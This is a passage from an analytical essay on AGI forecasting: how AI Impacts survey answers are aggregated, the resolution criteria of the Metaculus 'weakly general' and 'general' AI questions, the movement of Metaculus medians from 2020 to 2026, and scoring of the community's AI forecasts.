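Adamczewski also treated HLMI and FAOL, which AI Impacts reports separately, as two wordings of one question and combined the answers. The two wordings get equal weight, although more people answered the HLMI question. The table compares the resulting dates with those from the organizers' method.

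| Answers included | How Adamczewski combined them | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean of probabilities, as published | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Mean of probabilities, as published | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

Pooling the questions is the main reason the 50% date moves to 2073, since switching to the median hardly changes that date for either question alone. The median affects the other two columns more. The pooled 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the published method's 80% date for either question, which couldn't happen if Adamczewski had averaged the pooled probabilities. Averaging would also put the chance of full automation by 2048 at about 35%, halfway between roughly 50% for HLMI and just under 20%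 for FAOL, whereas the median puts it at 20%.

The argument for pooling is that people will quote only one date anyway, and when given two, they choose the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Quoting both dates can still mislead readers. Sarma and colleagues give both 2047 and 2116, but they wrongly say that FAOL requires "economic deployment" in addition to capability. Both questions were only about feasibility. The mistake makes the 69-year gap look like the time companies would need to adopt a finished technology, so readers have no reason to suspect that the researchers' answers are inconsistent.

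Pooling has a similar drawback, because readers who see only the single date of 2073 can't tell that the answers were inconsistent. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the people who named years with the people who named probabilities, and their dates disagree too. That is a fair point about consistency, but readers of the pooled date still miss the warning they would get from seeing both dates.

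### The disagreement behind the date

Researchers disagree far more than any of these dates suggests. In the pooled data, a quarter of them put the chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the forecasts ranges from 25% to 100%.

Part of this spread comes from mixing different versions of the question, but researchers who answered the same version also disagree widely. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, 15% of researchers answered 10% or less and another 15% answered 95% or more. Even for a job as familiar as retail salesperson, the middle half of the answers ranged from a 30% to a 90% chance of full automation by 2043.

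The charts in Grace and colleagues' article show a narrow band around the combined curve, which a casual reader could mistake for a sign that the researchers closely agree. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and indicates how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign that opinions had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

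Adamczewski is most confident about the change that shows this spread. Adamczewski is also highly confident in the flexible curves, which barely affect the dates, but only moderately confident in pooling HLMI with FAOL. Adamczewski's confidence in using the median is "very low", and Adamczewski considers the organizers' mean a reasonable option too. Citing 2073 as the corrected version of 2047 would therefore be wrong. The 26-year difference is better evidence of how far a careful analyst can move the date using the same survey answers.

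To interpret a single year quoted from a survey, readers need to know which question respondents were asked, what probability the year stands for and how widely the respondents disagreed. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of one year, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The method of combining answers also matters when comparing survey rounds. AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in December 2024 and planned to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds. If it reported a pooled median for a later round and someone compared that with 2047, researchers' forecasts could appear to have moved decades later even if no researcher had changed their mind.

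## The Metaculus AGI questions: what would count as the milestone

The first Metaculus question on AGI began as a response to expert surveys. Its background text, as copied in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance wouldn't reach 50% until 2100 or later. The question's author hoped the Metaculus community could narrow this range. But Metaculus scores its forecasters, so the author had to replace HLMI with four tests that a judge could check.

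Seven months later, Matthew Barnett added the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), which has four harder tests. The table compares the two lists of tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
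| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects |
| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding test, at the first attempt |
| Acting | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

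On each list, a single "unified" system has to pass all four tests. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of four specialist programs.

Neither question has resolved. Metaculus still listed the "weakly general" question as open in the second half of 2026. The "general" question was open in early December 2026, when its median forecast was April 15, 2030.

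### Passing as a person

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, describes the format of its finals, which had four rounds. In each round, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and they switched pairs between rounds. A program had to fool half of the judges to win silver.

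The organizers last held the contest in 2019, apparently without judges, so no AI can win the prize now. For this reason, a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened, with forecasts from five people. The "weakly general" question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, which someone else could run.

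The best-known candidate is an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When*, a play-money prediction market, pointed out that the test lasted only five minutes. If Loebner judges were equally easy to fool, GPT-4.5 would fool at least two out of four about 94% of the time. But a judge with 25 minutes has far more chances to find and press on a weak point. According to the LessWrong post, this makes the Loebner test the hardest of the four "weakly general" tests.

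The silver standard is also noisy. If a program were impossible to tell from a person, judges could only guess, so it would fool each of them half the time. It would fool at least two of the four judges 69% of the time (11 cases out of 16) and fail the rest by chance, so it's unclear how it could pass "reliably".

A program can also fail by showing more knowledge than a person would have. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, observed that giving the exact population of Norway isn't very humanlike. A lab that wanted its model to pass would have to train it not to show some of its abilities, which has little to do with general intelligence.

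The two-hour test in the "general" question is much more demanding, and five-minute chats are poor evidence of whether an AI could pass it. One successful demonstration is enough to resolve the question, provided that Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. But someone has to organize the test, and an AI company gains little by proving that its product can pass as a human for two hours. The question could therefore stay open for years after AI becomes able to pass.

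### Exams that AI has outgrown

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must be the trophy. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four "weakly general" tests passed. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

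That count is generous. It relies on the short Turing test, and the question requires a "robust version" of the Winograd test, so success on the original set of sentences might not be enough. It also combines results from three different models, but a single system has to pass every test. Still, a newer model could very probably pass both written tests. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A model with that score should reach the SAT threshold, which was 600 in 2016, without much difficulty.

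In the text that Our World in Data reproduces, the SAT criterion also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can rarely check this for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Metaculus has loosened the MMLU test. An older copy of the criteria, in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires at least 75% in every subject as well as an average of 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a saved copy of the page showing that only the average remained by March 2026. A model that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last would fail under the old rule but pass under the new one. The change probably won't affect when the question resolves, because AI has already mastered MMLU. A separate Metaculus question about that, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (isinlor, 2020), resolved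 to June 20, 2025. But anyone who made a forecast under the old rule and never updated it now has a forecast on a slightly different event.

The coding test is harder to judge. A summary in Longterm Wiki, from around early 2025, put coding and robotics furthest behind. Coding has improved a lot since then, and given METR's results on three-hour software tasks, models can probably solve most interview problems.

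A score of 90% on APPS may be slow to appear. The coding results that AGI Society lists for Astra come from newer tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, and labs have little reason to run old ones. Old benchmarks can also contain mistakes. If more than a tenth of the APPS problems had faulty answer checks, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%.

### A game and a model car

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, says the "weakly general" question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remains open because of Montezuma's Revenge. In this 1980s game, the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The post also found that Operator struggled with spatial relationships, so the game would have been a real obstacle for at least that agent.

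That is much less clear now. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by itself. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep.

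The Atari test was more or less meant to measure how quickly a system learns a new environment, so the obstacle today is more likely that nobody has properly tested a strong general model on it. But success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee success at the game. Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, and a model that thinks for several seconds before each move would need someone to slow the game down. The phrase "equivalent of" 100 hours seems to allow this. A judge would also have to decide whether a model that has read walkthroughs of the game can still count as learning it from "just visual inputs".

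Assembling the model car is the test AI is most likely to be failing for lack of ability, since it requires manual dexterity as well as understanding instructions. The criteria name a particular kit, a Ferrari 312 T4 from about 2021, and link to an archived copy of the publisher's assembly guides. An "equivalent" model also counts, so the test can still be run if the kit goes out of production.

The community's forecasts suggest that people expected a requirement other than conversation to take longest. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a test that also lasts two hours but is stricter, because the judges and the human participants must be experts on how AI systems fail. In October 2025 its median was May 2029, while the median for "general" AI was October 2033. The car task in the general AI question is the obvious explanation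 for much of the gap, though only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for the general AI question.

### Who decides, and for which date

A question can resolve without anyone running all the tests. The rules, as Our World in Data and Manifold reproduce them, accept a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it can meet the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks can also decide by majority vote whether a system qualifies. For "weakly general" AI, they vote only if people dispute this.

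Developers have come close to making such a statement. After the release of Astra, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived." AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test, so their remarks don't meet the rules. If Brockman had said that Astra could pass the four tests in the "weakly general" question, that statement alone might have resolved it.

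A question also resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. If a panel decided in 2028 that Astra had qualified, the "weakly general" question would resolve to a date in 2026. The milestone may therefore have been reached while the question is still open, so a careful forecaster might leave some probability on past months.

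### Too late or too early

Some people think AI has already passed the milestone. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, discusses a February 2026 *Nature* article in which Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that human-level machine intelligence has arrived by any reasonable criteria, and that general intelligence means breadth and depth rather than perfection. This view is far from a consensus. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimized prompts.

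If the view in *Nature* becomes widely accepted, the "weakly general" question could stay open long after most people agree that AGI exists, because it also requires a system to play an old video game and pass an imitation of a defunct contest. Anyone who looked only at the forecast would conclude that AGI had not yet arrived.

A system could also meet the criteria without being generally capable. A lab could train one model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd sentences, human-sounding chat and Montezuma's Revenge. That model would arguably count as "unified", because it could do all four tasks and talk about what it was doing, even if the extra training had made it worse at other work. The "general" list is harder to game, but a system could pass it and still be unable to manage a long project without help, which is a large part of most jobs.

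Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the "general" question won't deserve the name AGI. This is weak evidence because the market is tiny and its creator will settle it by personal judgment, but it does show that stricter criteria didn't remove the worry that a system could meet them without being AGI.

Readers can't correct for both errors by shifting the median in one direction. For the "weakly general" question, a late resolution now looks like the bigger risk, because models became useful across a wide range of work before any single system had been shown to complete the list.

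### Forecasting the wording or the idea

The details of the resolution criteria matter less if forecasters ignore them. People who use the Metaculus dates disagree about whether the community is predicting when AI will pass the tests listed in the question or when it will reach AGI in some broader sense. If forecasters mean the tests, the result shouldn't be quoted as a date for machines that can do all human work. A forecast of AGI in the broader sense may be more relevant to that question, but then the tests no longer define what the date means.

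Some people clearly read the criteria. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against the milestone because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. A LessWrong post on the Loebner Prize compared the contest's rules with the community forecast, which then gave a 25% chance of meeting all four criteria by July 2024, and described that outcome as hard to imagine. The criteria were not all met by then, which is consistent with a 25% forecast.

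Other people answer from a question's title without reading the detailed criteria. In the comments on *Bioweapons are an existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked a voter in an AGI poll about the Metaculus criteria. The voter said they had read only the poll questions and had used their own definition of AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual task. The mistake is easy to make, though one voter in a different poll is little evidence about Metaculus.

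The factors listed on the "general" question's page also suggest that forecasters may not be focusing on its specific tests. Metaculus lets users list factors that could move a forecast, and in December 2026 the top ones included funding for AI companies, regulation and a war over Taiwan. None mentioned a robot, a model car or a Turing test, though people forecasting when a robot will assemble a model Ferrari would presumably discuss robots. This evidence is only suggestive, because funding and regulation could affect progress on those tests too.

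The dates for Montezuma's Revenge also fit poorly with a strict reading. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes, a time limit 200 times shorter than the one in the "weakly general" question. A month earlier, the median for "weakly general" AI was August 2027. If the game was the last test left, as Mollick's count implies, something other than the game must explain why the "weakly general" date was more than a year later.

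Forecasters may have doubted that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, or expected a long wait before anyone tried all four tests on one system. A specialist program might also be enough for the 30-minute question, which only 62 people had answered. Or many forecasters on the larger question may have been waiting for something that felt more like AGI. The community median probably mixes forecasts of the stated criteria with forecasts of that looser milestone, in unknown proportions.

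The two medians differ by about three years, so forecasters aren't treating the questions as the same. This doesn't settle the dispute, because forecasters who read only the titles could still give different dates based on the word "weakly" in one of them.

### A milestone with no test

The HLMI definition avoids these problems with outdated tests because it doesn't mention any contest or benchmark that could lapse, so AI Impacts could put the same definition to researchers in 2016 and 2023. No lab could meet it by training a model for a few chosen tests, since it requires machines to beat human workers at every task.

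The disadvantage of the AI Impacts definition of HLMI is that it includes no test and no judge. That might not matter if machines became better at everything within a few months, because few people would dispute the result. If progress were gradual, people could disagree about whether HLMI had arrived, for example over whether caring for a patient counts as a "task" if patients insist on a human nurse. Metaculus has a procedure for settling such disputes, though its questions may end up dating an odd event. Anyone who wanted to score the researchers' 2047 forecast would first have to devise a test.

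## How the Metaculus dates moved from 2020 to 2026

The criteria for the two AGI questions have hardly changed since 2020, but the community's dates have moved a long way. The "general" median went from roughly 2070 to 2030. The "weakly general" median went from the early 2030s to the 2040s, then to about 2025, and was at 2027 in July 2026. News about AI caused some of this movement. The rest came from how Metaculus combines forecasts, changes in who was forecasting, and time passing without the milestone being reached.

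### Two falls and a long wobble

*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a roundup of forecasts on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the first large fall. The "weakly general" median had been 2033 at one point in 2020 and later spent about a year around the 2040s. In April 2022 it dropped back to 2033 in about a week. Three AI advances came out around the same time: DALL-E 2, an image generator; PaLM, a large language model; and the Chinchilla paper, which suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently.

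The median date for "general" AI started much later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts it about 50 years away in 2020. Just after the April drop, Gaensbauer (2022) asked forum readers for figures in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, and one reply gave medians of 2032 for "weakly general" AI and 2045 for "general" AI.

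The second fall came over the next eleven months, which included the launches of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Ten days after GPT-4 came out, Leong (2023) published *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

| When | "Weakly general" median | "General" median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2033 | About 2070 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*; 80,000 Hours |
| April 20, 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | Gaensbauer |
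| March 24, 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus; Metaculus |
| March to July 2025 | February 7, 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| September 5, 2025 | April 16, 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
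| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 | Metaculus |

Two of these readings are hard to date. The question had 1,645 forecasters when the median was February 7, 2027, so that reading falls between early 2025, when there were 1,591, and July 2025, when there were 1,663. The July 2026 reading could be from as late as October, but July fits better because the lower quartile for "weakly general" AI was September 23, 2026. In October, that would have put a quarter of the probability on dates already past.

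Since 2023 neither date has followed a steady trend. The "general" median shifted later by more than three years during 2025, and by December 2026 it had returned to within two weeks of its February 2025 date.

### How the community prediction works

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and orders them from oldest to newest. The forecast in position *n* gets a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. The community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on each side.

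On a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them have to enter or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially. For 1,800 forecasters, that is about 42 people. The weighting formula gives the 42 newest forecasts about 40% of the weight, the newest 60 just over half, and the newest 200 about 92%. A date attributed to "1,800 forecasters" therefore mostly reflects the 200 or so who entered or updated a forecast most recently, and the newest 60 could set it by themselves if they agreed.

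A forecast loses weight when other people forecast after it, regardless of how much time has passed. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, warns that a week-old forecast may count for little during a rush of interest, while a three-year-old forecast keeps all its influence if no one has forecast since.

*Kairosis*, a paper on combining forecasts, proposes another weighting scheme, which estimates when the crowd's opinion probably last shifted and gives the most weight to forecasts made since then. It did better than the standard methods on geopolitical questions. It seems well suited to a question like "weakly general" AI, where long quiet periods alternate with bursts of news, though success on geopolitics doesn't guarantee that it would help there.

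### Moving the median without changing a mind

New forecasters can move the median date even if nobody changes their mind. In about a month around the April 2022 drop in the date, the number of people forecasting "weakly general" AI rose from 284 to 354. If none of the original 284 had updated their forecasts, the 70 newcomers would have held almost nine-tenths of the weight and essentially determined the median.

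Some of the original forecasters surely updated, so the fall probably came from both new forecasters and changed opinions. The reply that gave Gaensbauer the April figures also cautioned that new forecasters had been joining because of recent developments. People who sign up because of an AI release are likely to be the ones who found it exciting. Comparing the people who already had a forecast in March 2022 with those who joined in April would show how much of the fall came from a change in who was forecasting.

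Regular users can have the same effect by resubmitting unchanged forecasts. Metaculus lets people "reaffirm" a forecast, which enters the same numbers as a new forecast and so gives them more weight. If 60 people who expect AGI late all reaffirmed on the same afternoon, the community forecast would jump to a later date.

Many forecasters never return to update their forecasts, and a forecast stands until its owner changes it or Metaculus withdraws it. By default, Metaculus does this after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is sensible for a question lasting a year. But the "weakly general" question runs from 2020 to 2200, so a forecast can stand for 18 years, and the rule can't remove any before 2038.

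The scoring also gives forecasters little reason to return and update their predictions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score is an average over the whole scheduled life of a question, and any time after an early resolution counts as zero. A year of careful updating on the "weakly general" AI question therefore affects about 1/180 of the final average.

Still, very old forecasts probably matter less than this suggests. The "general" question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and has about 1,900 now, so roughly 400 forecasts must be newer than that. Even if nobody else updated, all the older forecasts together would have only about 1% of the weight. Forecasts a few months old are more likely to be a problem, because they still count and may include probability on dates that have since passed.

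### What happens when a date passes

In September 2025, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general" AI had quartiles of January 10, 2026, April 16, 2027 and May 19, 2030. These quartiles show how much the forecast date should move if January 10 arrives, no system has met the criteria, and forecasters have learned nothing else.

Removing the quarter of the probability that lay before January 10 leaves 75%, and the new median is the date that splits this remainder in half. The old curve reached 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% on that date, which is halfway between the old median (50%) and the old upper quartile (75%). A straight line between those two dates puts the new median at about the end of October 2028. The real curve probably flattens over that stretch, which would make the answer a few months earlier.

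So the median moves about a year and a half later in four months, without any bad news about AI. In general, if *F*(*t*) is the old probability that the milestone happens by date *t*, and it hasn't happened by date *s*, the new probability is

(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*)).

The website doesn't make this adjustment for forecasters, so it happens only when they return and update their forecasts. The example also leaves out the chance that a later ruling will date the milestone to before January 10.

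By the same calculation, waiting alone should have moved the September forecast to about May 2029 by June 20, 2026. The actual median that day was June 2028, which was 14 months later than the September median but almost a year earlier than the calculated date. On balance, the people forecasting in June seem to have been more optimistic about AI than those forecasting in September, even though their median date was later.

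The effect on the "general" question is larger. In February 2025 its quartiles were October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038. If forecasters had since learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, the median should have been 2033 or 2034 by December 2026. It was still April 2030, so forecasters must have seen a lot of good news about AI in the meantime. 80,000 Hours notes that the median became two years later between February 2025 and February 2026, and the passage of time without AGI could account for all of that shift.

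### Why a good forecast shouldn't drift

A forecaster who expects to raise their probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. A well-calibrated forecast should therefore equal the average of its possible future values. It will still move, often by a lot, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average.

This rule applies to the probability of the milestone by a fixed deadline, but not to the median date, as the January example shows. In September 2025, the milestone had a 50% chance of happening by April 16, 2027. There was a 25% chance that it would happen by January 10, which would raise the figure to 100%, and a 75% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower the figure to 25/75, or about 33%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%, the same as in September. But it was predictable in September that the median date would probably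 move later.

Median forecasts tend to move later as time passes without the milestone being reached, so this drift isn't a sign of bad forecasting. A steady move toward earlier dates is more suspicious because it goes against that tendency.

### Was the fall a mistake?

Between 2020 and 2023 the "general" median moved from about 2070 to about 2033, so the community's probability of reaching the milestone by 2033 must have risen to 50% from a much lower level. One interpretation is that forecasters had been badly wrong and kept correcting themselves in the same direction. The usual reply is that the evidence changed, since nobody in 2020 had seen ChatGPT.

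In April 2022 the community gave "weakly general" AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026, and a year later it gave about 50% to an even earlier date. That large a change doesn't show that the first forecast was a mistake, because good forecasters should expect such changes fairly often. Half of all forecasts that reach 50% should come true, and only a quarter of events given a 25% chance happen, so up to half of those 25% forecasts can rise to 50% at some point without any mistake. A rise from a few percent would be more surprising, which makes the 2020 "general" forecast look worse than the 2022 one.

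Commenters on Leong's post tried to predict which way the dates would move. One fitted a straight line to the "general" medians and found that they were falling by 5.5 years per year, which would make the forecast date meet the actual date on October 9, 2025. A line through only the medians from 2022 onward fell by 16 years per year and met the actual date on October 31, 2023. In October 2025, the median was still eight years away. Another commenter pointed out that the dates had moved later throughout 2021 before they turned. Extrapolating the recent trend would have failed in early 2022 and again in 2025.

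The best argument that the shift was a mistake is that forecasters should have expected news like this. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* found the April releases no more impressive than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and counted four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade. If such an advance comes along every two years or so, one more shouldn't have halved the remaining time from 20 years to 10.

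The roundup suggests that forecasters may have been reacting to one another's alarm as well as to the models. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just published a despairing post that alarmed the community but said little new about dates. The timing of the turn doesn't help much to separate the two causes. One of Leong's commenters placed it in December 2021, months before the April releases, and another replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month.

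At least one forecaster tried to allow for this. *Updating my AI timelines* describes a substantial change of mind "even after adjusting for the bandwagon effect". One reason was that its author had expected regulation to delay the economic effects of AI by 20 years and now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable. Their median for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally momentous happens, was still 2047.

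The fall from 2020 to 2023 probably reflects both new evidence and an overdue correction. The releases after April 2022 were strong evidence, and researchers' own HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in 2023. But the April 2022 drop was too large for the news that accompanied it, which suggests that the dates in the 2040s had been too late, that the crowd overreacted, or that new forecasters had shifted the median. The 2023 date for "weakly general" AI, about 2025, has also passed without a resolution. That date may have moved in the right direction but too far, though its passing is weak evidence by itself.

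### Speed and noise

Metaculus forecasters could update at any time, so they reacted sooner than the survey could. They cut years off their dates in April 2022, while the researchers' shift appeared only in AI Impacts' October 2023 round, a year and a half later. Neither group's date for human-level AI has yet proved right.

A large crowd also keeps its forecast more current than a small one can. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* argues that ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon might beat a crowd of 200 on that day, but the 200 may do better over two years because some of them are always updating their forecasts.

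The drawback is that the dates often move in ways that mean little. Between July and September 2022, the "general" median moved from June 2036 to July 2043. In the second half of October 2025, the "weakly general" date moved two months later while the "general" date moved about four months earlier. It is hard to think of news that would delay the easier milestone and bring the harder one closer, so at least one of those moves was probably noise.

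Forecasts on related questions can also be inconsistent. In July 2026, the Metaculus median for the time between "weakly general" AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, but the medians for "weakly general" and "general" AI were 38 months apart. Together, these figures imply that superintelligence will arrive before a system that can pass the "general" tests. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the gap between two medians needn't equal the median gap and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, but it suggests that few people check one forecast against another. The mismatch was worse in March 2023, when a commenter on Leong's post noticed that the same two figures were about three and a half years and eight years.

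*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts across Metaculus were less accurate on questions where the community had moved more, but the correlation was weak (0.262). That leaves over 90% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and hard questions may produce both more movement and more error.

A change of a few months in either AGI date is therefore not worth interpreting. The new "weakly general" date in July 2026, for example, was well inside the middle half of the June forecast, which ran from November 2026 to March 2032. Larger changes are more informative, especially when both dates move together, as they did that summer. Even then, readers can't tell from the medians whether the same people changed their minds, which is easier to see in a panel where the same experts answer every month.

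## Community forecasts scored: the Metaculus record and the 2025 AI Digest survey

Neither of Metaculus's AGI questions has resolved yet, so any case for trusting their dates must rest on the community's record on its other AI questions. By early 2023, more than 150 of those had resolved, on subjects from lab funding to export bans, and people disagreed about whether the forecasts had been much better than guessing.

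### A score close to chance

In March 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked up the community's Brier scores on Metaculus's track record page. The score was 0.126 across all yes-or-no questions, but 0.237 on those filed under artificial intelligence. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the writer called the AI forecasts close to random. About 36.5% of the AI questions had resolved yes, and giving that probability for every one would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community, though nobody could have known the figure in advance.

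Metaculus replied that the critic had sampled only a small part of its AI questions. It counted 152 resolved questions across four AI categories, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a number or a date. The community scored 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions, while a person who picked probabilities at random would average 0.33.

The reply also argued that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores close to 0.25 on questions that could easily go either way. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

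This is a good answer to the claim that the community was badly calibrated, but the critic had said that it was close to chance. Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be no better than chance, as when someone gives 50% for heads on every coin flip.

The gap between the community's score of 0.207 and the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get is better evidence, though 64 questions can't measure it precisely. If the typical forecast was around 30% or 70% and well calibrated, each question would score 0.09 or 0.49, and luck would typically move the average over 64 questions by about 0.023. The gap of 0.043 is a little under twice that, so the yes-or-no forecasts probably contained some information, but not a lot.

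The result was much clearer for the 88 questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a full probability distribution. If a question's scale runs from 2020 to 2030, the forecast implies a probability that the event will have happened by each date, and the CRPS is the average of the Brier scores of those probabilities. The community averaged 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the scale, and Metaculus put the odds of such a lead arising by luck at less than one in a thousand.

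That is encouraging for the AGI questions, since their answers are also dates. But an even spread over the scale is a weak baseline, because the question's author chooses the scale. If the scale for a question about a lab's revenue ran from zero to a trillion dollars, a forecaster would need no skill to rule out the top half.

### Two forecasts from one crowd

Metaculus computed two forecasts from its users' entries. The community prediction supplies the AGI dates that people quote. The "Metaculus Prediction" gave more weight to users with good records and then "extremized" the result, moving probabilities away from 50%, for example from 70% to 80%.

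| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted version did better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on numbers and dates. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the Metaculus staff who wrote the reply, noted in the comments that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions and that extremizing made this worse. The best Brier score, 0.182, therefore doesn't support an AGI date, because it comes from a different aggregate and a different type of question.

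Very few of the scored forecasts looked far ahead. In the critic's data, only 13 AI questions had a forecast from a year before they resolved. The community's average score at that distance was 0.254, no better than answering 50%, although the weighted prediction scored 0.107. Only one AI question could be scored three years out, and only eight questions on any topic could be scored five years out. These samples are too small to show that the community fails at AI questions a year ahead, or to show anything about its accuracy on them at three years.

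Metaculus acknowledged a related limit. Its AI questions covered laws, company strategy and the popularity of research fields as well as what AI could do, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular question.

A newer score is far better, but it doesn't show that forecasts about AI have improved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares language models with the Metaculus crowd, gives the community a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The community's score covers Metaculus questions in general, and the community was always better at those than at AI questions. Scores also depend on when they are measured. In 2023 the community's score across all topics was 0.126 when averaged over each question's life and 0.092 at resolution, by which time the answer was often nearly known.

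### The milestones that haven't happened

Scoring milestone forecasts before their deadline can make an accurate crowd look wrong. Suppose a crowd gives each of a hundred milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2035, and that probability is exactly right. By 2027, perhaps two of them have happened. Only those two questions have resolved, so anyone who scores the resolved questions will find that the crowd called two events unlikely and both happened.

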